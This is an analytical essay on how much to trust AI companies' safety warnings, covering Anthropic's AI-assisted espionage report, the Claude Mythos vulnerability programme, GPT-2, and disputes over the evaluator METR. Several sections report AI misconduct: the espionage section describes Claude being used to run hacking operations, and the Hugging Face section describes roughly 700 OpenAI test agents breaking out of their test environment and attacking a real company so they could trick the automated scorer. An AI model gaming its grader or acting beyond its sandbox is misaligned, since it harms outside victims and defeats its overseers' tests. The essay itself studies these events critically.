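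The most quoted number was the AI's share of the work, 80 to 90%, which Anthropic has described in three ways. Anthropic called it a share of "the campaign" in its announcement and of "tactical operations" in its full report. In December, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told a US House hearing that it was a share of work that had "previously required humans". Hackers have long used programs that scan thousands of machines or try thousands of passwords, so by a simple count of operations, such programs already did nearly all the work. Only Graham's version implies that Claude replaced people, and Anthropic has not published the calculation behind it.

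It would be more useful to know what the same group could have done without Claude. Graham's preliminary estimate was that one operator using Claude did the work of a ten-person team. But most of the attempted break-ins failed, and Graham acknowledged that the group had used no fundamentally new techniques. Claude also made things up, including passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

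Anthropic disclosed these limits itself. It also corrected the announcement the day after publication, changing a claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second at its peak to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The company was right to correct this quickly and openly, although the original had exaggerated the speed by a factor of hundreds.

### Murphy's demand and LeCun's charge

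Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded by calling for urgent, tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", as The Stack reported. LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that lawmakers would regulate open models out of existence.

In its announcement, Anthropic advised security teams to try using AI for defence, and developers to strengthen their safeguards and share information about threats. It did not ask for a law. Murphy called for regulation, and LeCun treated that as Anthropic's purpose. Any researcher could face the same charge if a politician takes up their finding. LeCun did have some grounds for it, though, because Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 only two months earlier.

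LeCun also had a stake in the argument. His employer, Meta, had built its AI strategy around releasing the weights of its Llama models, and he had long argued for open models. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* noted that he was reportedly preparing to leave Meta, but leaving would not have removed his stake.

LeCun's charge also doesn't fit the incident well, because the attackers used a closed model. But the incident supports an indirect argument against open ones. Graham told Congress that Anthropic could detect and stop the attackers because they had to use its systems. He was arguing for limits on chip exports to China, but the same reasoning applies to open models, since a developer can't ban a group that runs a copy on its own machines. LeCun was right to expect that people might use the incident against open models, but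 that isn't a reason to doubt that the incident happened.

By December, Anthropic did have requests for Congress. Graham wanted lawmakers to give the government's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis, create formal channels for sharing threat information, and keep the restrictions on chip exports. None of these measures would ban open models, but the chip restrictions would slow Chinese laboratories, which compete with Anthropic and publish many of the leading open models.

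### Nothing for defenders to check

Security specialists had a separate complaint, which did not depend on Anthropic's motives. Investigators who report a break-in usually publish *indicators of compromise*, traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, so that other organisations can search their own records for them. Anthropic published none. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that defenders therefore could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them. If several organisations had found the same traces, there would also have been evidence for the story beyond Anthropic's word.

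heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same criticism and that another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "a marketing stunt". The Stack noted that only a month earlier the security firm Volexity had published indicators in a report on a group with suspected links to China that also appeared to use AI.

The Stack also recalled an embarrassment from 2024, when Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, said that a Claude model could find complex flaws in source code. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix. This is a better reason for doubt than a guess about motives, because it suggests that the company once published a security claim without checking it properly.

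Some other doubts were weaker. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, a specialist in complex break-ins, said he refused to believe attackers could make these models do things "that nobody else can". His own difficulties with the models were some evidence for this, but a well-funded group that builds software around a model may get much more out of it than most users do.

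Graham later testified that Anthropic had collected indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other AI companies. A company may have good reasons to keep such details private, since the details can identify victims or show attackers how they were caught. Sharing them privately may have helped those partners, but it gave no evidence to the specialists who doubted the story.

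Graham also explained why Anthropic blamed China. The attackers used a sophisticated network to hide their location, their targets matched known Chinese interests, and they kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks and national holidays. Several other countries share China's time zone, and attackers can fake their schedule, so the attribution depends heavily on the network evidence, which outsiders have not seen.

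### What later evidence added

Politicians of both parties took the report seriously. Some described it carefully. Hassan and Ernst (2025), a Democratic and a Republican senator, attributed its claims to Anthropic in a letter to the National Cyber Director. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "partially autonomous" in its full headline. But at the hearing, one subcommittee chairman went beyond Anthropic's own account by saying that such attacks now needed "little to no human interaction". Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, referred to about 30 "US targets", whereas Graham had described them as foreign governments and global companies.

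No outside investigator seems to have publicly confirmed or refuted the thirty targets, the Chinese sponsorship or the 80 to 90% figure. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" group, but it compiles what others have reported, so its entry is not independent confirmation.

The more general claim, that attackers can hand much of their work to AI, has held up better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported that the method used in the November case had since spread to every class of attacker the company had investigated. This evidence also comes from Anthropic, but outsiders can check more of it. The case study of a Russian espionage group includes indicators, and Microsoft published its own report in July on one of the methods that group used. These cases make Anthropic's account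 of the 2025 campaign more plausible than Tentler thought, though they can't prove it correct.

### A model kept from the public

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, 16 years old, was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

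Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Its programme, Project Glasswing, gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Their task was to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Some partners were not neutral judges, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in Anthropic or agreed to.

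The company described a few flaws that the makers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a document. Changing one letter of the document changes the code, and nobody can practically recover the text from the code. When Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw, anyone can recompute the code and check that the company hasn't changed the text since April. The hash doesn't prove that the flaw is serious or that the model found it without help. Anthropic had offered no similar way to check its claims in November.

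Simon Willison, the developer who had looked closely at the blackmail study, supported the restriction in a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

### Whether cheaper models could find the same flaws

Within days, Stanislav Fort challenged the idea that this work needed Mythos. Fort works at AISLE, a competitor with its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models the relevant code for two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Most of these models can be downloaded by anyone. All eight spotted the first flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of text). The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model worked out the whole problem, and another labelled the code sound.

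Sceptics cited the test widely, but *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* pointed out that Fort had told the models where to look and given them hints. Fort had said plainly that the test did not show that such models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves. Picking out a suspicious passage among hundreds of thousands of files is a large part of the job.

A follow-up test that Fort added two days after the announcement showed that models could also raise many false alarms. Fort gave six models the first piece of code before and after its repair, three times each. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. If one piece of code in a thousand had a serious flaw, a scanner that caught every flaw but raised false alarms on two-thirds of the sound code would produce about 666 false alarms for each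 real flaw. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code might be lower, because repaired code still looks a lot like the faulty version. Fort concluded that the system that directs a model and checks its answers matters more than the model itself.

Later work supported part of that conclusion. AISLE's *System Over Model* reported that small models could scan an entire codebase and find real flaws without being told where to look, and that software maintainers had confirmed some new ones. In August, APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) described how a researcher had replicated such finds with commercial models and a specialised workflow. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported mixed results from another security company, Vidoc. One public model reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, while another missed it every time.

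This is a good objection to the claim that Mythos was unique, and to the idea that restricting one model would keep the ability from attackers for long. But it doesn't reduce the danger. If cheap models that nobody can withdraw can find serious flaws, software makers have more reason to fix those flaws quickly. Anthropic itself wrote in April that other developers would soon have similar models.

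### The UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute was better placed to judge, because it had run the same kinds of tests on AI models since 2023 and had no product to sell. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says governments thought they needed independent verification and that the institute received early access to the model.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

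The institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target, because its simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed to finish a second simulation. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which the institute tested in May, finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first simulation could easily be luck, but one success is enough to show that a model can complete such an attack.

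The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader replied under the post that Schneier couldn't know this either without the data Anthropic was withholding. The institute's tests are hard to reconcile with his claim but don't quite contradict it, because they mostly measured a broader skill, attacking systems.

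### Flaws confirmed, and flaws fixed

Anthropic reported on May 22, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. While testing Mythos, Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Mozilla's engineers had to agree that something was wrong before they changed their code, so these fixes are much stronger evidence than Anthropic's own count.

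Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Found to be real and serious | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Serious flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Of these, known to be fixed | 75 |

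Most of the flaws Mythos reported were real, but it often rated them as more serious than they were. Anthropic projected from these rates that the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That estimate is fair if the checked flaws were typical, but too high if the checkers started with the most promising ones.

Schneier found it "weird" that software makers had fixed so few flaws and objected to Anthropic's "trust us" attitude to the details. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) passed on an even lower rate to an open-source security mailing list. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of 97 fixes, about 6%. In its May update, the company had already given reasons for the low number of fixes: most reports were recent, it had probably missed some fixes, and volunteer maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked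 it to slow down.

The explanation is plausible, and secrecy is easier to defend here than in November. Publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, and the industry customarily waits about 90 days. The details can also come out once a repair is widely in use, whereas nothing similar obliges Anthropic to publish the evidence about the Chinese group.

### Sacks, governments and banks

In April, David Sacks took this warning more seriously than the blackmail study, but he still accused Anthropic of a pattern of scaring people.

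Governments mostly reacted by testing the model and giving practical advice. The UK institute urged organisations to install security updates promptly, control access and keep good records. In the United States, Anthropic discussed the model with officials, and it said it worked closely with the government before adding about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the new organisations, which came from more than 15 countries and included providers of power, water and healthcare. The US government later issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the April warning contributed to that order, the company lost business because of the warning that it had not chosen to give up.

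JPMorganChase joined at the launch. Anthropic also reported that Mythos had helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Banks had a reason to take part whatever they thought of Anthropic's motives, because they could run the model on their own software and see what it found.

### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

OpenAI called a model too dangerous to release before Anthropic did. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only a small version. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, worked at OpenAI then.

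OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. That same month, two young computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full version in November 2019 and said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

GPT-2 became a standard example of a false alarm, which is only partly fair. OpenAI had said that it was unsure of the danger and wanted to test a cautious way of releasing models, and later models did make convincing fake text cheap and common. But the warning was premature for GPT-2, so anyone who remembered it had reason to ask in April 2026 whether they were seeing another false alarm.

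### Why the second warning fared better

Four differences might explain why the Mythos warning persuaded some people who distrusted Anthropic.

| | GPT-2 | Espionage report | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Small version public; selected researchers studied larger ones | None in public | UK government tests; software makers confirmed flaws |
| Revenue forgone | Little, as OpenAI had no product to sell | Little | General sales, at least for a time |
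| Use for defenders | Time to study ways of detecting fake text | General advice; indicators for partners only | Specific flaws to repair |
| Demand for a law | None for restrictions | None from Anthropic at first, but Murphy made one | No specific law |

The outside checks are the most natural explanation, because specialists had complained in November about the lack of them. But Sacks gave his opinion in April, so the repairs and figures reported in May can't have influenced him. At the launch, outsiders had only a few repaired flaws to examine and the partners' word to rely on.

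Holding back the model is a costly signal, but it is hard to say how costly. The $100 million in credits is valued at Anthropic's own prices, and the service presumably cost less to provide. Participants would later pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so the programme also introduced large customers to an expensive product. A commenter on Schneier's post thought the timing suited Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

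The use for defenders may matter because it lets companies check the claims themselves. A company that receives a report of a flaw can look for it in its own code, whatever it thinks of Anthropic. Readers of the espionage report could do little except decide whether to believe it.

Neither announcement demanded a law. The difference was that a senator demanded one in November, and LeCun was answering him. The GPT-2 case suggests that avoiding such a demand is not enough, since OpenAI asked for no restrictions and was still accused of hype.

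The two Anthropic cases can't show which of these explanations is right, because all four differences favoured Mythos, and any one or several of them could have produced the better reception. The warnings also differed in that one was about a past event, which nobody can repeat, and the other was about an ability, which testers can measure again. AI models had improved in the five months between them, so a claim that seemed far-fetched in November may have seemed ordinary by April.

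It is unclear how much better the second warning was received. LeCun attacked the first and Sacks partly accepted the second, but they are different people, and Sacks was comparing Mythos with the blackmail study, not the espionage report. Schneier remained unconvinced by Mythos in June. An experiment like those with the fictional Dr Wilson could test each explanation separately by showing people the same cyber warning with and without an outside test, a withheld product, a list of repairs or a call for a law.

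## The September 2026 dispute over AI warnings and their testers

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked another company. By mid-September, a researcher had left Anthropic with a warning that spread around the world, Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower AI development, and President Trump had called such fears a hoax. Critics who had suspected the companies now also suspected the outside testers, above all METR, a small nonprofit that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities. Some thought METR exaggerated the danger and others thought it went easy on the companies, but its published reviews don't fit either charge well.

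### An attack that nobody staged

The target was Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set several models to work as agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, without the safeguards it puts on its public products. Forlini (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI knew where the attack had come from. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI found that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

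OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26 alongside OpenAI's own report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 that joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

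The attack on Hugging Face was much better evidence than the blackmail tests that AI models can take harmful actions nobody asked for. No researcher had rewritten a scenario until the models misbehaved, and the victim was the first to report the attack. OpenAI confirmed METR's count of 700 agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The attack began inside a test but reached a real company's systems, though it was not the blackmail "in the wild" that Sacks had said was missing.

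It provides little evidence of how often such things happen. Some of the ExploitGym problems may have been impossible, and OpenAI had given the agents far more computing time than its customers get. The company reported that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22%. That suggests the behaviour depends heavily on hopeless tasks and large amounts of computing time, which rarely occur together in ordinary use.

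The investigation also had a limit that later critics mostly ignored. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at July 7 to 13, although the activity leading up to the breach had begun in May. They could therefore describe what the agents did, but not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them weeks earlier. OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators used the same phrase in the Planned Obsolescence post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that it "might be the last one we get". The investigator wrote that these were personal views, not those of their employer or colleagues. Keeping the alarm out of the official report was sensible, but anyone who suspected METR's staff of expecting the worst could now quote one of them. However, the post's title suggests that this investigator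 had not expected the attack.

### From a resignation to "a HOAX"

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The thread had 173 million views by late September, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported Coxon and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years.

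These statements were testimony rather than a demonstration. Ball pointed out in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that people had made the same claims for years, and complained that journalists had shown little interest in where the claims came from. Like Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, Coxon was likely giving up shares worth millions of dollars, which suggests that the fear was sincere but not that it was justified. The Hugging Face report contained more information about what AI models do, but it was Coxon's thread that set off weeks of coverage.

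By September 12, Dario Amodei had published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging the leading US companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. Amodei also proposed that each company give outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

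President Trump responded on September 14. The Associated Press reported that he called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and Johnston quotes a post by Trump calling fears of AI "taking over the World" "a HOAX". Around the same time, the White House shared a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct charity where it will do the most good, and its donors have funded a large part of AI safety research.

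Amodei's essay made METR a natural target. Until then, METR had mostly written reports that specialists read. Now Amodei had presented it as the reason to trust his company, which many people distrusted, so anyone who wanted to reject his argument had to address METR.

### The charges against METR

METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praised this candour but thought the disclosure understated the problem. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside, and that the same standard would rule out many of METR's staff.

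Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

Gyges traces the funding from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it funded the Llama study. The foundation's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. The foundation also funded the research centre that METR split off from. METR seems to have mostly cut that tie, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved knew where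 the money would end up, but concedes that this is impossible to prove. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars.

On the day Trump called the fears a hoax, Bass (2026) posted on X that one donor's foundation held more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares. If that is right, a 1% change in Anthropic's value would change the value of the foundation's shares by about $77 million, over seven times the RAND grant. This would give the donors a real motive to protect the company, but it would affect reviews only if they also rewarded kind reviewers or punished harsh ones. Bass and Gyges infer that they do from the structure of the funding, and neither identifies a review that a donor changed.

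Two of Gyges's objections would apply even to an evaluator with no conflicts of interest. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also has no legal power, so Anthropic could ask it to leave at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Both are good reasons to reject Amodei's comparison with banking.

In late November, Bak-Coleman (2026) extended the argument in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wants AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman mapped the links and found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. The test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust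 in the assessment". Bak-Coleman invites readers to apply that test to an imaginary case in which the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity that depended on oil money funded the inspectors.

Many people would trust such inspectors less, with some reason. But Barnes and Bero's research on tobacco compared the conclusions of reviewers with and without industry ties. Bak-Coleman's map shows only the ties, and a similar comparison would be difficult because so few people who can evaluate these models have no ties to the companies or their donors. That scarcity is a problem for the field whether or not it has affected the findings.

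### Too alarmist or too lenient

The critics disagree about which way METR is biased. Bass places it in an "Anthropic Network". In Bass's account, Anthropic's rising value funds both METR and a separate "AI Doom Machine" of alarming journalism, and the alarm creates demand for evaluators. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI evaluators to the experts who pressed social media companies to remove disinformation. It also attacks the METR chief executive's views on immigration, which have no bearing on how many agents attacked Hugging Face.

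Gyges has the opposite fear, that METR will reassure the public about a company it cannot really check. Bak-Coleman sides with those who find the field alarmist, calling claims that AI is about to destroy humanity "crank claims", but he objects to the evaluators because they may be too close to the industry to oversee it.

Some White House officials and AI executives also told Curi that the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. Yet the White House favoured letting the industry find ways to police itself. If closeness to the companies is a reason to distrust METR, it is a stronger reason to distrust self-policing.

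A reader's suspicion about METR's leaning should change how much weight they give its verdicts. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk from a model is low, and METR then reports that it is low. The figures below are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values.

| The reader thinks METR is | Chance it would say "low" if the risk is low | Chance it would say "low" if the risk is high | Belief that the risk is low, after METR says so |
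|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.95 | 0.30 | 93% |
| Too lenient | 0.95 | 0.80 | 83% |
| Too alarmist | 0.60 | 0.05 | 98% |

People who share Gyges's suspicion should hardly be reassured, but those who think METR aims to spread fear should be the most reassured, because METR has passed up a chance to frighten people.

### What METR answered, and what it published

METR told Curi that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the OpenAI board only after the investigation had ended. The first answer rebuts Bass's statement that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll", at least as most people would understand it, but doesn't address the complaint about donors. The second is consistent with the dates, since Axios reported the appointment on September 9, two weeks after METR published its report. Under an auditor's rules, it would probably still matter when the discussions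 about the seat began. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community had always been small and that people from the labs were well suited to judge models. This is true, but it is also what the critics were complaining about.

Gyges had accused METR of complicity for failing to correct Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had said it did not mean to claim that it had audited anything or was "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". That counts against the idea that METR had always posed as a regulator, but it doesn't settle whether METR should have repeated the disclaimer in September, when Amodei was proposing a much larger role for it.

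METR's reviews of Anthropic are better evidence than its replies. METR published two of them months before the dispute, so it can't have written them to answer these critics. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but called several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe, and wrote that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

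The October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, is the harshest. It considered Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

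That review counts against both suspicions. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would not have called its report far from adequate, and one trying to spread fear would not have agreed that the risk was low. Bass could reply that his theory predicts this combination, since it lets Anthropic keep selling its models while making the case for more evaluation. That reply is fair, but it makes the theory very hard to test. Bass had already counted Coxon, who accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, as a product of the Anthropic Network.

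A better reply for Gyges's side is that Anthropic could veto the October review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR disclosed the terms, but outsiders cannot know whether Anthropic would have vetoed or cut a harsher review. The September terms for METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 were looser still in one respect, because Anthropic could review and edit METR's first draft before METR approved the final version (METR, 2026).

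In November the problem became more visible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That may well be a good reason, but without the evidence readers must take METR's word for much of the argument, which makes it harder to set aside questions about who METR's staff know and who pays them.

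### Who spread the attacks

Johnston, writing for the newsletter Model Republic, asked whether the backlash was spontaneous or organised. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", that METR is untrustworthy, and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a long time, and all spiked just after Coxon resigned.

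Johnston found that much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political organisations. They included the industry-linked advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of that advocacy, and the *All-In* podcast. Other frequent critics had no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismissed the fears as industry hype.

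Johnston's analysis helps show who was speaking, but it is weaker evidence of coordination. A thread that tens of millions of people see will set off a burst of angry replies whether or not anyone organises them, so the timing fits both explanations. Johnston also chose accounts by searching for these lines of attack and picking out those that promoted them. This can show that industry-linked accounts were prominent among the loudest critics, but not what share of all criticism they produced. To show that the backlash was unusually organised, he would have needed to run the same search on accounts spreading Coxon's warning, many of which probably also have ties to one another and to a small number of donors.

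Johnston also has a side in this argument. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises, and the people he was studying were attacking groups like his. He granted that AI safety groups were well funded and deserved scepticism, and said that the accusation of a paid campaign fitted "the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". If so, that is a reason to look closely at both sides' claims, but it doesn't make them false. METR's staff, for example, have the same friends and indirect donors whether a venture capital firm or a lone blogger points them out.

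### Three arguments that it is not a plot

In October Alexander responded to the broader accusation that AI companies warn of catastrophe to sell their products, distract people from present harms or turn regulation to their advantage. He called all three explanations "clearly false" and gave three reasons.

His first point was that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted safety research to be given higher priority. He added that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three "godfathers" of deep learning, had begun campaigning full-time about the danger.

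This is strong evidence that company marketing departments did not invent the fear. It doesn't quite show that outsiders are "just as concerned", because Alexander gives no matching figure for company employees, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. Hinton was not always an outsider either, since he worked at Google until 2023. Ball would object that academics have absorbed the industry's way of talking about intelligent machines. But he also cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings as earlier versions of the story. Bostrom, a philosopher, and Hawking, a physicist, had no AI products to sell, so these examples fit badly with Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story on everyone else.

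Alexander's second reason was that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Besides Amodei's 2013 discussion of superintelligence, he quotes a 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, worried that competing developers would neglect safety and hoped they could learn to cooperate. That year Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed that OpenAI help build a coalition of labs to avoid an arms race. "We Must Pace the Frontier" therefore revived an idea Amodei had held for nine years, and he did not think it up to help Anthropic sell shares in 2026.

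These people's long history together is convincing evidence that their fears are sincere, but it also makes it harder for them to check one another independently. Hedley now runs Guidelight, one of the evaluators in the AI Evaluator Forum, and Bak-Coleman uses Hedley's career as an example of the revolving door.

The third reason was that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The events of September offer some support for this, since the warnings brought Anthropic a hostile president and a public that increasingly wanted to slow its industry down. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Amodei's list of safety measures that had cost the company money, such as strict biology filters and the delay in releasing Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic little choice.

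This argument is weaker than the other two, because companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies and because the general public may not be the audience a company most needs to impress. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that a warning about extinction also advertises the product's power. An investor or a corporate customer might hear it that way even if it frightens most voters.

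Alexander's arguments work well against the idea that the warnings are a plot by people who don't believe them. They don't rule out that Anthropic sincerely fears AI and also uses its warnings to get the regulations it prefers. Mowshowitz thought the bill Anthropic drafted for Congress was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints Mowshowitz lists, added that the bill seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's models.

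### What the public believed

In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, published on September 16, 63% of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The exact figure comes from Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and most reports rounded it to two thirds. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, while 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent. About 26% thought AI leaders were issuing their warnings as a marketing stunt, and 48% agreed that development should pause.

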